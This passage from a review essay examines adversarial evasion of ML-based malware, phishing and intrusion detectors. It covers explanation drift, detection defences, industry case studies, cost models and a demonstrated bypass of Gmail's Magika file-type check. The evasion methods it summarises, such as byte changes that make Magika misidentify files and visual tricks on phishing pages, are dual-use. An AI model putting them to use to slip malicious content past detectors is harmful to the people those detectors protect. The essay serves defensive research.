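If an attacker changes x_i by d, its SHAP value changes by w_i × d, so the SHAP values of features with large weights drift most. The explanation is still correct, because the input has changed. Drift alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation would mislead an analyst.

In their later paper, Rajhans and Khawarey tested random forests and XGBoost on four datasets and summarised the drift in an explainability stability index (ESI). If D(ε) is the average drift at attack strength ε, then

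ESI = 1 − the average of D(ε) / D(ε_max) over all strengths from 0 to ε_max.

The index is 0.5 if drift grows in proportion to the attack's strength, and close to 0 if nearly all the drift appears as soon as the attack begins. Dividing by D(ε_max) removes the size of the drift, so a model whose SHAP values hardly move can have the same index as one whose values change completely.

The ZOO attack makes tiny changes to the input to estimate which way the score falls. XGBoost's score is flat almost everywhere and jumps at certain values, so ZOO mostly finds no slope and makes nearly random changes. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that work. The accuracy under attack in the table is an average over all attack strengths, and the ESI comes from ZOO.

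| Dataset | XGBoost accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy under ZOO | Accuracy under Square Attack | ESI, XGBoost | ESI, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 98.1% | 98.0% | 36.2% | 0.111 | 0.287 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 97.4% | 88.6% | 29.9% | 0.068 | 0.142 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (smart devices) | 99.8% | 97.3% | 46.0% | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 99.9% | 99.7% | 43.8% | 0.056 | 0.140 |

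On the phishing data, ZOO barely changed XGBoost's accuracy but shifted its SHAP values. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to fool a detector can still steer an analyst towards the wrong features. They may well be right, and such an attack would be an easy way to waste analysts' time. But the ESI can't establish this, because it doesn't measure how far the values moved or whether the analyst would see a different ranking.

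The comparison between the two kinds of model is even less reliable. Over five repetitions with different random splits, XGBoost had the lower ESI every time on UNSW-NB15, but only three times on NF-ToN-IoT. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost had the higher ESI even though its average drift was about ten times that of the random forest. That factor is also uncertain, because the software gives the two models' SHAP values in different units.

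The attacks also changed each feature separately, so some of the altered records couldn't come from real traffic. On the other hand, the attacks weren't designed to shift the explanations. An attacker who tried to do that might shift them more with changes of the same size.

### Using explanations to spot altered inputs

If attacks disturb explanations, a defender might recognise an altered input by its unusual explanation. Tao and colleagues presented an early defence based on this idea, Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), for face recognition in 2018. AmI identifies the neurons that respond to features people understand, such as eyes and noses. It strengthens these neurons, weakens the others and runs the picture through the network again. If the result changes, AmI flags the picture, on the assumption that the original decision was based on something other than the face.

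Tao and colleagues reported detection rates of 85% to 98% for AmI. In 2019, Carlini showed that attacks could fool the original and the adjusted network in the same way, so that AmI found no difference between them. Ma and Ye re-examined both claims in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025). With the published code and default settings, they got rates of only 19% to 66%. They could match the original figures by changing how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons, but different attacks needed different values. An operator doesn't know which attack is coming, so couldn't choose the value in advance.

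Ma and Ye also point out that the original test set contained only adversarial pictures. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100% on it. Their own results show how much this matters. They ran an attack on 6,705 pictures and used a setting that made AmI very sensitive:

| | AmI flagged | AmI passed |
|---|---|---|
| The picture fooled the face recogniser | 1,320 | 0 |
| The picture did not fool it | 4,948 | 437 |

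AmI caught every picture that fooled the recogniser, but it also flagged 92% of those that didn't. Only about 21% of its alerts concerned a successful attack. (The pictures that failed to fool the recogniser had still been through the attack, so the share of ordinary photographs that AmI would flag could be different.)

The sensitive setting also caught three pictures that, like Carlini's, had fooled AmI at its default setting. That doesn't refute Carlini, because the three pictures came from the run against the default setting. Ma and Ye didn't report a new attack designed for the sensitive setting, so only the default setting has faced an adaptive attack, and it failed.

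*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to traffic from 105 smart devices. A neural network first classifies each traffic record as benign or malicious, and SHAP assigns a value to each of the record's 39 features. These values form a fingerprint of the decision. An autoencoder, the type of network that Kitsune uses, is trained only on fingerprints of unaltered traffic. If its error in reproducing a new fingerprint exceeds a threshold, the system flags the record as altered. The team set the threshold so that 99% of unaltered validation records would pass.

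They tested the system with three attacks that use the classifier's gradients. FGSM takes one large step, PGD takes many small ones, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. Each row of the table covers 10,000 records.

| Test records | Errors of the SHAP-based system | Errors of an adversarially trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (wrongly flagged) | 45 | 265 |
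| FGSM (missed) | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD (missed) | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool (missed) | 96 | 3,351 |

Sharma and colleagues included unaltered records in their test, which avoids the flaw in AmI's original test. They report a low false positive rate of 0.45%, but it isn't clear which records the rate covers. One formula in the paper takes fingerprints only from malicious traffic. If the test did the same, the rate doesn't measure errors on benign traffic, which makes up most of what an operator sees. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the comparison system was trained on altered records. Its SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool are identical to the last digit for all 39 features. Two such different attacks are very unlikely to produce identical values, so at least one set is probably wrong.

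The more important gap is the attacker. She knows everything about the classifier, but all three attacks ignore the autoencoder that checks the fingerprints. To get past the complete system, she would need an altered record x′ that meets two conditions:

- the classifier labels x′ benign;
- the autoencoder's error on the SHAP values of x′ stays below the threshold.

This is an explanation-preserving attack in Noppel and Wressnegger's classification. Meeting both conditions is harder than meeting one, so the defence may well require more effort from the attacker, but this experiment doesn't show how much more. Sharma and colleagues cite the argument that explanations could serve as a defence if they resist manipulation, but didn't test whether their own explanations do. Their detection rates of 99% and above apply only to an attacker who doesn't account for the SHAP check.

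## Why do researchers and practitioners leave the adversary out?

Practitioners who build machine-learning systems say that nobody asks them to plan for an adversary, that no one in particular is responsible for it, and that they don't expect an attack. Researchers face other obstacles, such as unsuitable datasets and tests that need a lot of resources, but there is much less evidence that these obstacles are why they leave the adversary out.

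A proposed cause is graded as measured if somebody has counted or timed its effect, reported if the people concerned gave it as their reason, and conjectured if it is only a plausible explanation. Several causes get a mixed grade because somebody has measured the obstacle but not whether it deters anyone. Ignorance of the problem probably explains little in research, since most of the researchers in Arp and colleagues' audit who neglected the adversary acknowledged the omission in their papers.

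### Obstacles for researchers

Critics suspect that researchers focus too much on beating earlier detectors on familiar benchmarks. Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider made this complaint about network intrusion detection, and reviewers have measured how often researchers reuse the same few public datasets. But public datasets also save researchers the work of collecting data, so it remains a conjecture that they leave the adversary out because high scores are rewarded. Adding attacks to the benchmarks would help only partly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness, lists eight assumptions that this research makes without testing them. The most consequential, according to the review, is that a defence is safe if it withstands a fixed set of attacks. New attacks regularly get past defences that withstood the old ones, so a leaderboard ranking may soon stop indicating how robust a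 defence is.

Some public datasets, such as the phishing data that Allagan and colleagues used, contain only feature values, so researchers have no page or file to edit. This helps explain why researchers stop at feature-space attacks, but is a weaker explanation for why they run no attack at all. Companies may also withhold original data because it is sensitive. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about their most pressing security challenges, and eight answers concerned the difficulty of sharing data. Any effect of this difficulty on detector research is conjecture.

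Even with the original files, a researcher has to know how to change them without breaking them. Montaruli and colleagues had to write and test six kinds of rewriting for Python packages alone. Practitioners in industry also seek specialist knowledge. Of the 271 surveyed by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 37.8% relied on an expert in their field of application, and another 4% wanted one but had not found one. Researchers may skip attacks because they lack such skills, but this is conjecture, and the obstacle should shrink as more teams publish their tools.

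The time that adaptive tests take is a slightly better supported explanation, because one team gave it as a reason. Ponte and colleagues said that adapting their attacks to their whole malware detector would have taken too long. At about eight seconds per file, emulating 100 versions of each of their 700 malicious files would take about six and a half days on one machine, and the team had 37 configurations to test. But they still attacked the detector, so time explains only why they used a weaker attack.

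Researchers also have no agreed adversary to test against, so robustness figures from different papers are hard to compare. This may make the figures seem less worth producing. Apruzzese and colleagues documented the disagreement, but its effect is conjecture. The disagreement is also a weak excuse for leaving the adversary out, because researchers can always state their own threat model.

The fall in scores is the best measured of these obstacles. Montaruli's phishing detectors caught nothing under the optimised attack, and Drebin's F1 fell sharply once Kan and colleagues tested it on later apps. A researcher who runs such tests has a lower score to report in the abstract, and may reasonably fear that referees will prefer a paper that leaves them out. That preference is conjecture, but somebody could test for it by giving referees versions of the same paper with and without these results.

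Adaptive tests of neural-network defences went from rare to routine between 2017 and 2020, even though they were still laborious and lowered the defences' scores. Whether researchers run such tests therefore probably depends at least as much on referees' demands as on the work involved.

### Does the field reward attacks more than defences?

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that researchers get more credit for breaking AI systems than for protecting them. Zhang labelled the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy as attacks, defences or neither and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 at security conferences and journals and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers at all four conferences that Arp and Apruzzese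 audited, but defence papers were in the majority at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences.

Zhang's main explanation is that attack and defence papers have to prove different things. An attack paper needs one system that fails under one set of conditions. A defence paper is supposed to show that the protection holds for many models and datasets and against attackers who adapt, without making the system much slower or less accurate. Each new AI product also gives attackers something new to try, so it is easier for an attack paper to be original. A defence may look temporary because somebody could break it next year, but discovering a weakness remains prestigious. University researchers can often demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, whereas a practical defence may require changes to hardware or to a production system. Companies that build good defences also have little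 reason to publish them.

The overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while another, on certified defences, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The last three rows of the table are sums of Zhang's counts for the individual reviews, so papers cited in more than one review are counted more than once.

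| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, without duplicates | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16, with duplicates | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified defences | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |

For a second group of surveys, Zhang reports an average ratio of 2.15 to 1. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites twice as many attacks as defences and another cites half as many, the average is 1.25, even though the two may cite equal numbers in total. The 16 surveys for which Zhang lists both counts cite a total of 641 attack papers and 442 defence papers, or 1.45 to 1.

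The imbalance at security conferences is more convincing because Apruzzese and colleagues found a similar ratio, roughly 2.6 to 1, in an audit that didn't rely on citations.

Zhang considers two objections. The first is that researchers must learn how systems fail before they can protect them, so an emphasis on attacks may be appropriate. Zhang replies that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when the field was already maturing, and that researchers mapped some kinds of attack years ago. The second is that good defences exist but are hard to put into practice, so more papers wouldn't help. Zhang partly accepts this and calls for both investment in deployment and more public research.

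The measured counts don't establish the conjectured incentive, because attack papers would also outnumber defence papers if they were quicker to write and referees treated both kinds equally. Acceptance rates for each kind would help to distinguish these explanations. The argument also bears only indirectly on detectors. Judging by their titles, none of the 16 reviews is about malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and a paper that proposes a malware detector without mentioning evasion is neither an attack nor a defence in Zhang's sense. Still, the unequal standards may help to explain why people write such papers. A designer who claims high accuracy but not robustness avoids the strictest tests, and an adaptive attack can't refute her claim.

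### Awareness and ownership in companies

The evidence about practitioners comes mostly from their own accounts. In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who develop models or prepare data for them. The interviews lasted 80 minutes on average. They recruited participants on Upwork, a freelancing platform, with an advertisement that did not mention security. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence.

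Participants mostly learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree required, which rarely included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing emails. Three participants had encountered the subject at university and could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Research papers took too long to read and seldom explained how to use their results. Some participants also held beliefs that left their systems exposed. One worked for a company that let outsiders send inputs to its model, but thought attackers would have to break into the company's internal systems before they could evade the model.

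Their tests resembled those in performance-only studies, measuring precision, recall and F1. Some also asked colleagues to try odd inputs. Only one had deliberately tested a model for weaknesses an adversary could exploit, and none monitored a model in use for attacks on such weaknesses.

When asked who was responsible for protecting models, participants named security staff, web developers or the company's owner. But they often had little contact with the security staff, and only one knew of a team with this specific job. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues had found the same problem in interviews with 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Some expected their machine-learning service provider to supply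 robust models, and many security analysts assumed that popular programming libraries were already safe.

Practitioners may have more protection than they realise. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 interviews. Eight of the 15 participants mentioned a measure that defends specifically against attacks on machine learning, but participants often thought of it as an ordinary part of building a model, not as security. An interviewer who asks only about "defences" may therefore miss some. But nine of the 15 believed they already had something that worked as a defence, and that belief can be a reason not to test.

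*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) attributes low awareness largely to how little universities teach about the subject. This claim is based on earlier studies of practitioners, so it isn't independent evidence.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adds little evidence. The study surveyed 12 professionals and concluded that those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. However, its appendix gives the statement used to measure concern as "Machine learning is essential in today's computer ecosystem." Agreeing with that does not indicate concern about attacks, so either the appendix is wrong or the conclusion is unsupported.

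They also gave 15 students two hacking exercises. Twelve solved the first, but nobody solved the second, which required poisoning a chatbot's training data. Nine had previously learned about website attacks from such exercises, and only one had learned about adversarial machine learning. The students and the professionals answered different questions, so the study can't show which group is more aware. The team warns that its sample of professionals is too small to represent the industry.

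### Time, money and accuracy

Participants in Mink and colleagues' study said that short deadlines left them no time to learn about defences, let alone build them. One, who worked in military intelligence, estimated that a company would need three or four experts and spend millions of dollars a year. Others wanted to import a ready-made defence from a library they already used, but none knew of one. A participant in the user survey *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025) worried about the effort of adding protective checks to each model separately, which suggests that even a ready-made defence may take work to install.

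Practitioners also worried that defences would reduce accuracy. One of Mink and colleagues' participants thought customers would accept a loss of accuracy if the alternative was the collapse of the project. Others ruled out any loss, especially in finance, where mistakes cost money directly. About two-thirds of Kakkad and colleagues' professionals also expected security measures to affect accuracy. The worry has some basis, since hardening lowered ordinary detection in several of the malware experiments. But hardly any of Mink and colleagues' participants had tried a defence, so most were speaking from expectation rather than measurement.

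### Perceived risk

In Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, 17.2% of practitioners thought an attack on their AI systems within a year was likely or very likely, and 49.6% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Some explained why they considered evasion irrelevant. The team counted 11 answers saying that an attacker couldn't reach the model's inputs, ten saying that the threat didn't fit the application, and seven doubting that anyone would bother. (Five answers referred to training data, which an attacker doesn't need to touch for evasion.)

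This survey also comes closest to measuring how perceived risk affects protection. Practitioners who expected attacks, or whose organisations had already suffered one, reported more protective measures. Those who knew more about adversarial machine learning also rated attacks as more relevant. These correlations don't show that changing practitioners' beliefs would improve protection. The measures included general precautions such as documentation and incident-response plans, which wouldn't make a model harder to evade. The team recruited partly in an online community for a robustness-testing tool, so its participants may have known more than most practitioners.

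The 2023 survey, led by the same two researchers, gives a rough check on the belief that attackers lack access. In it, 48.1% of participants said outsiders couldn't query their model. The conditions for white-box evasion existed in 4.1% of cases and those for black-box evasion in 34.6%. Many practitioners may therefore be right that attackers can't access their systems, but for about a third, this belief would be a poor reason to ignore evasion. The figures depend on what participants knew about their own systems, and real access may be wider.

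Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker. Of 11 black-box attacks in an earlier review, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. Most systems allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. Higher limits account for 24.1% of participants (7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6).

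### How much the answers say about detectors

Mink and colleagues' participants forecast sales, valued property, transcribed calls and did similar work. None described a job detecting malware, phishing or intrusions, although one did not disclose their job. Someone who forecasts sales may have no adversary and may be right to spend nothing on defence, whereas a malware detector has an adversary by definition.

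The findings on awareness and perceived risk are therefore the least likely to carry over to security detectors. In the 2022 survey, the 15 participants from IT security organisations rated evasion as more relevant than the other participants did. The 2023 survey had a slightly larger share from cybersecurity companies, 13.7%, but the team did not test whether access to models differed by industry. It probably does, because many companies can keep strangers away from a model's inputs, while a detector has to examine files, messages or traffic that strangers send.

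Problems with ownership and resources seem more likely to affect detector teams too, since they also have deadlines and divide their work, but this is conjecture until somebody interviews enough of them. One hint comes from the participant who specialised in military intelligence, who worked in a field where attacks were common, had colleagues who specialised in machine-learning security, and took adversaries seriously. Even there, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it.

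### Why drift and explanations go untested

None of these studies investigated why people don't test adaptability or explainability, so the reasons given here are conjecture. They probably differ from the reasons people don't test robustness. To test adaptability, researchers need dated files and labels that cover months or years, but they don't need to know how to build an attack. Some datasets lack the dates, as Li and colleagues found with their benign Windows programs.

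Practitioners who expect no attack still have a reason to watch for drift, because it makes their models worse. One of Mink and colleagues' participants occasionally compared current data with data from a month earlier, and some participants in the 2022 survey named concept drift as a challenge. A low perceived risk of attack therefore can't explain why tests for drift are missing, though it can explain why tests against attacks are.

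Explainability is harder to test without people. A researcher can calculate SHAP values in an afternoon, but to find out whether they help, she needs analysts who will spend hours on realistic alerts. Few of the studies that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed included such a test. Explanation methods also lack a single score that would clearly rank one above another, so a good result may be harder to publish.

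Studying robustness, adaptability and explainability together multiplies the work. Suppose a team has three attacks, retrains its detector every month for a year and uses two explanation methods. Examining each property separately takes 3 + 12 + 2 = 17 tests. To learn how each explanation method behaves under each attack on each monthly model, the team has to cover

3 × 12 × 2 = 72 combinations.

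A fourth attack would add one test to the first total and 24 to the second.

The number of attacks the team has to run depends on the attacker's goal. If she only wants to change the label, the team can run each attack once on each monthly model, 36 runs in all, and apply both explanation methods to the results. If she also wants to manipulate the explanation, she may need a different attack for each method, so the team has to run all 72 combinations. Training also takes time. The slowest method in Li and colleagues' experiments needed 18.4 hours per update, or about nine days for 12 models. Testing only three of the months would leave 18 combinations, but the team might miss the month when the detector was easiest to evade.

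## Do real attackers justify the effort?

Researchers who have seen how attackers evade detectors in practice have mostly found simple tricks, such as blurring a logo. Companies therefore have some reason not to make optimised attacks their first concern. But simple tricks also get malicious inputs past detectors, and in one large email service an optimised attack may well have been the easier way to get past the detector.

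Most of the optimised attacks in research are gradient-based, meaning that the attacker uses calculus on a model's internals to find the most effective changes. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued against prioritising these attacks in a public discussion in 2022. He said that calculating the changes takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common. He also asked why a company should start with this threat when many attacks that are more common already get past its detectors.

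### Four layers at Facebook

One of the three industrial case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues concerns spam on Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, employs a member of the team. Researchers often imagine a single model that reads a post and either blocks or allows it. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers:

- Automation: is a script or bot doing the posting? This layer also stops attackers from sending many test posts in a short time.
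- Access: did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
- Activity: does the account behave like an ordinary user, for instance in how fast it acts?
- Application: does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

Researchers usually attack the kind of model that Facebook uses in the last layer of its defenses. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught her. Facebook may ban her, remove the post, ask her to prove that she is human, or wait before acting, and its response to the same post may vary. She therefore lacks the consistent feedback that Montaruli's simulated phisher used to defeat six detectors.

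If each layer missed 20% of spam independently of the others, only 0.16% would get through all four (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). Real layers are unlikely to be independent, because a spammer who takes over a real person's account may get past more than one of them by appearing normal. The case study is good evidence that attackers face a harder problem than researchers usually set, but it doesn't show how much harder, because it gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops.

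### A hundred evasive phishing pages

For the second case study, the team examined the records of a commercial phishing detector. It uses several image-recognition models to compare web pages with those of well-known brands, and it sends pages to analysts when its classification is uncertain. In July 2022, analysts received 9,174 such pages. Two team members looked through about 4,600 of them before finding 100 that seemed deliberately evasive. The rest had reached analysts for other reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from the training data.

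The tricks were simple, and some pages combined several. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped it or other elements on 20. On 16 pages they left out the company's name. For decades, phishers have used similar tricks against software that reads text from images.

Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that the phishers computed gradients, but they admit they can't be certain, since a finished page doesn't show how its maker chose the changes. Their sample is also limited to pages about which the detector was uncertain. A fully successful attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would have received it. The 100 pages are therefore better evidence about partly successful evasion than about the most capable attackers.

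Public records have a similar weakness. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The team's search for "evasion" found two, and "adversarial machine learning" found six. These low counts are weak evidence of how often attacks happen, because companies can report only the attacks they notice, and none of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for such attacks.

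Attackers may also be able to test their pages against a closed detector. A phisher can't query this commercial detector directly, but she can subscribe to the product, visit her own page and wait to see whether the company blocks it. The feedback is slow, but she needs only a subscription to get it.

### Do people notice the changes?

A phisher gains nothing by evading a detector if the changes make the page look suspicious to victims. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such changes raise suspicion among 470 people in the United States. Each participant rated the legitimacy of 15 pages shown as screenshots, seven genuine and eight phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and half saw evasive ones.

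Some of the evasive pages were among the 100 from the commercial detector's records. The team made the others by altering phishing pages in four ways until they evaded a random forest that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages with a 4% false positive rate.

| Phishing pages | Share that participants recognised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered by the team, with typing errors | 85% |
| Altered by the team, in three other ways | 50–56% |
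| Evasive pages made by real phishers | 63% |

Typing errors made the pages easier to recognise as phishing, but participants recognised the other three kinds of altered page about as often as ordinary phishing. They rarely mentioned the alteration, even when they correctly identified a page as phishing. For example, the team analysed 89 comments about pages with an added background image, and only 3 mentioned the background.

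The real phishers' evasive pages were easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages, and the difference was statistically significant. This doesn't prove that evasion made them easier to recognise, because nobody tested the same pages without it, and the phishers may have been careless. The pages also covered only eight of the study's fifteen brands.

An evasive page can be worth making even if people notice it more easily. Suppose a phisher sends 100 people to an ordinary page, and a detector blocks 98 of the visits. Two people see the page, and about one is fooled. If the phisher instead sends them to an evasive page that the detector never blocks, all 100 see it, 63 recognise it as phishing and 37 are fooled. These numbers combine results for different detectors, so they only illustrate the trade-off. Both kinds of page would probably fool more people in real use, because the participants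 knew they were looking for phishing.

### The price of getting past seven detectors

The third case study by Apruzzese and colleagues analyses a 2021 competition. Contestants had to edit the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, to get a phishing score below 0.1 from each of seven detectors. They couldn't see how the detectors worked, but they could submit as many versions as they liked and read the scores. The organisers ranked contestants first by successful evasions and then by the number of queries.

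Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, and by that measure the winners' attack took the least effort. But the two-person winning team made its last submission on day 42, while the person who came third had finished on day 12. The winners therefore spent up to 84 person-days, compared with at most 12 for third place. The true gap is probably smaller, because the winners deliberately waited to see how their rivals did. The fourth-place team probably spent little human effort on its thousands of queries, because it appears to have automated them.

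The competition supports Berlin's point that expertise and labour cost more than computation. But it suggests that the total effort can be small, because one person needed less than two weeks to defeat seven detectors. A criminal could also reuse the method on later pages until the detectors changed.

Such estimates go out of date when the labour gets cheaper. Chiuseni and colleagues had a language model disguise phishing texts, so a specialist no longer has to do all the work by hand. Their experiment shows the method is feasible, but only evidence from real campaigns can show how much money it saves criminals.

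### When a robust model pays for itself

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies should put ordinary accuracy and security first. They support this with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a company gives up by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

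z = A × p.

For a model with 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, before counting the computation needed to train it. Adversarial training may take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as standard training.

The formula gives an even stricter limit for the detector in the first section, which screens 1,000,000 files a day with 99% accuracy. If all 1,000 malicious files are disguised well enough to fool the ordinary model, it misses them all and raises 9,990 false alarms, a total of 10,990 mistakes. A robust model makes the same number of mistakes at 98.901% accuracy, so it makes fewer only if it loses less than about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

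But a missed attack usually costs more than a false alarm. If it costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives

z = r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p).

With r = 10, the robust detector can lose almost one percentage point of accuracy, or about 9,800 extra mistakes a day. Whether it is worth building then depends mainly on r, which an operator has to estimate. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan out of the lender's reach.

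They also rate how realistic nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge are, based on their own judgement. They consider poisoning unrealistic for most companies and attacks with full knowledge impractical, since anyone with that much access would have easier options. However, they rate evasion with limited knowledge as realistic and call a robust model an important defence against it. Their advice against robust models is aimed at the average company, so it doesn't necessarily apply to one that sells malware detectors.

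Their cheaper alternatives to a robust model include checking customers' identities before giving them access, adding rules written by people, and retraining often enough that an attack soon stops working. Identity checks hardly help a detector that must examine whatever strangers send. A fourth alternative, more useful for detectors, is for analysts to regularly pick decisions at random and label the inputs carefully. Because the sample would include inputs that the detector confidently passed, it would avoid the blind spot in the phishing study. The sample would have to be large, though. If analysts checked 3,000 random inputs and found no evasion, evasions could still make up about 0.1% of all inputs.

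Raff and colleagues then examine eight attacks that others have described as practical or as real incidents. Only one involves criminals, who used stolen photographs and faked video to fool a Chinese tax office's face recognition and collected $77 million with false invoices. The team thinks fingerprints or in-person registration would have been a better remedy than a robust model. That may be right, but the criminals had still studied how the system checked people and found a way round it.

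The number of criminal cases is low partly because the team left out attacks from its main source that people had carried out without any algorithm. Low-effort evasion is often done this way.

In the case closest to malware detection, outside researchers studied the antivirus product Cylance and found which content made it treat malicious files as benign. Attackers can buy antivirus software and examine it for as long as they like, so the usual argument that they lack access doesn't apply. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies here. They also recommend it for governments, banks and successful suppliers of models that other companies build into their products. For everyone else, they expect it to become more worthwhile over time, because optimised attacks will be the easiest option left once companies have closed the easier routes.

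### Are optimised attacks on intrusion detectors practical?

The argument about access is strongest for network intrusion detectors. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) make it in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, first released in 2023 and since revised. They drew a tree of everything an attacker would need and marked the branches that looked doubtful.

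An outside attacker can't access the feature values inside the detector, so she has to change real traffic. She doesn't know which features the detector computes from it and doesn't see the alerts. Some features depend on how the victim's computer replies, which she doesn't control. Others are linked to each other, or can't change without breaking her attack, as in Vitorino and colleagues' web-server example.

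elShehaby and Matrawy consider the three remaining routes possibly practical, but each has a drawback. The attacker can alter traffic blindly, but this sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect. She can infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, but these also vary for unrelated reasons. Or she can train a substitute model on traffic she has recorded, but in the study they cite, the simulated attacker had half of the real detector's training data.

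They also tested whether daily retraining would make an attacker's knowledge useless. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three models, then retrained the models on data from the following days, with no altered records included. The table gives the share of malicious traffic detected under PGD, one of their three attack methods.

| Model | No attack | Attacker's knowledge is current | One day old | Two days old |
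|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining helped, and elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise that accuracy recovered to more than 90% for all three models. But the first neural network still missed about 14% of the malicious traffic on the last day, up from none before the attack. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because the team altered the benign records too, which an attacker hiding an intrusion would have no reason to do. The experiment covers only three days of one dataset from 2018. The researchers also concede that retraining would probably not stop blind changes, which they regard as the most practical attack.

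In a second paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) again call gradient-based attacks on intrusion detectors "not particularly practical". They still use them to test about 2,200 neural network configurations, arguing that a model that withstands a worst-case attacker should also withstand weaker ones. A small network with one hidden layer and 30 features did best. The strongest attacks succeeded against it in fewer than 30% of attempts, compared with more than half against larger, adversarially trained networks.

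Since the small network needs no special defence, this would be an easy way to gain robustness, but the result needs checking. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of the advantage to gradient masking, which leaves the attacker with few useful gradients. The k-Winners-Take-All defence also masked gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues still broke it. All the attacks on the small network used gradients, so its resistance to blind changes, which its designers think are the most likely attack, remains untested.

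### A weak point in Gmail's malware checks

An attacker who faces several layers of defence may not have to defeat the strongest one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, examined how Gmail checks attachments. Gmail first compares a file with signatures of known malware. It then identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents, because running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive.

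Gmail added a neural network called Magika to its older methods of identifying file types. Google had good reason to do this, because Magika raised the F1 score for identifying files by 12%, which let Google send 11% more files to specialised document scanners. But Magika's developers warned that they hadn't designed it to resist attacks. They also publicly released the exact version Gmail used, so anyone could compute its gradients.

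Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Researchers searched for changes to those bytes that would make it misidentify a file's type without breaking the file. Changing 13 bytes worked in 90% of cases across seven common file types, and changing more bytes always worked. A misidentified file can go to a scanner that isn't built to find its kind of malware.

With permission from the Gmail team, the researchers then sent a malicious PDF to an account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. This was a single demonstration, and it depended on using a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed. The researchers also had to get round Gmail's other ways of identifying file types, so the file arrived without its usual extension and some recipients' computers might have failed to open it.

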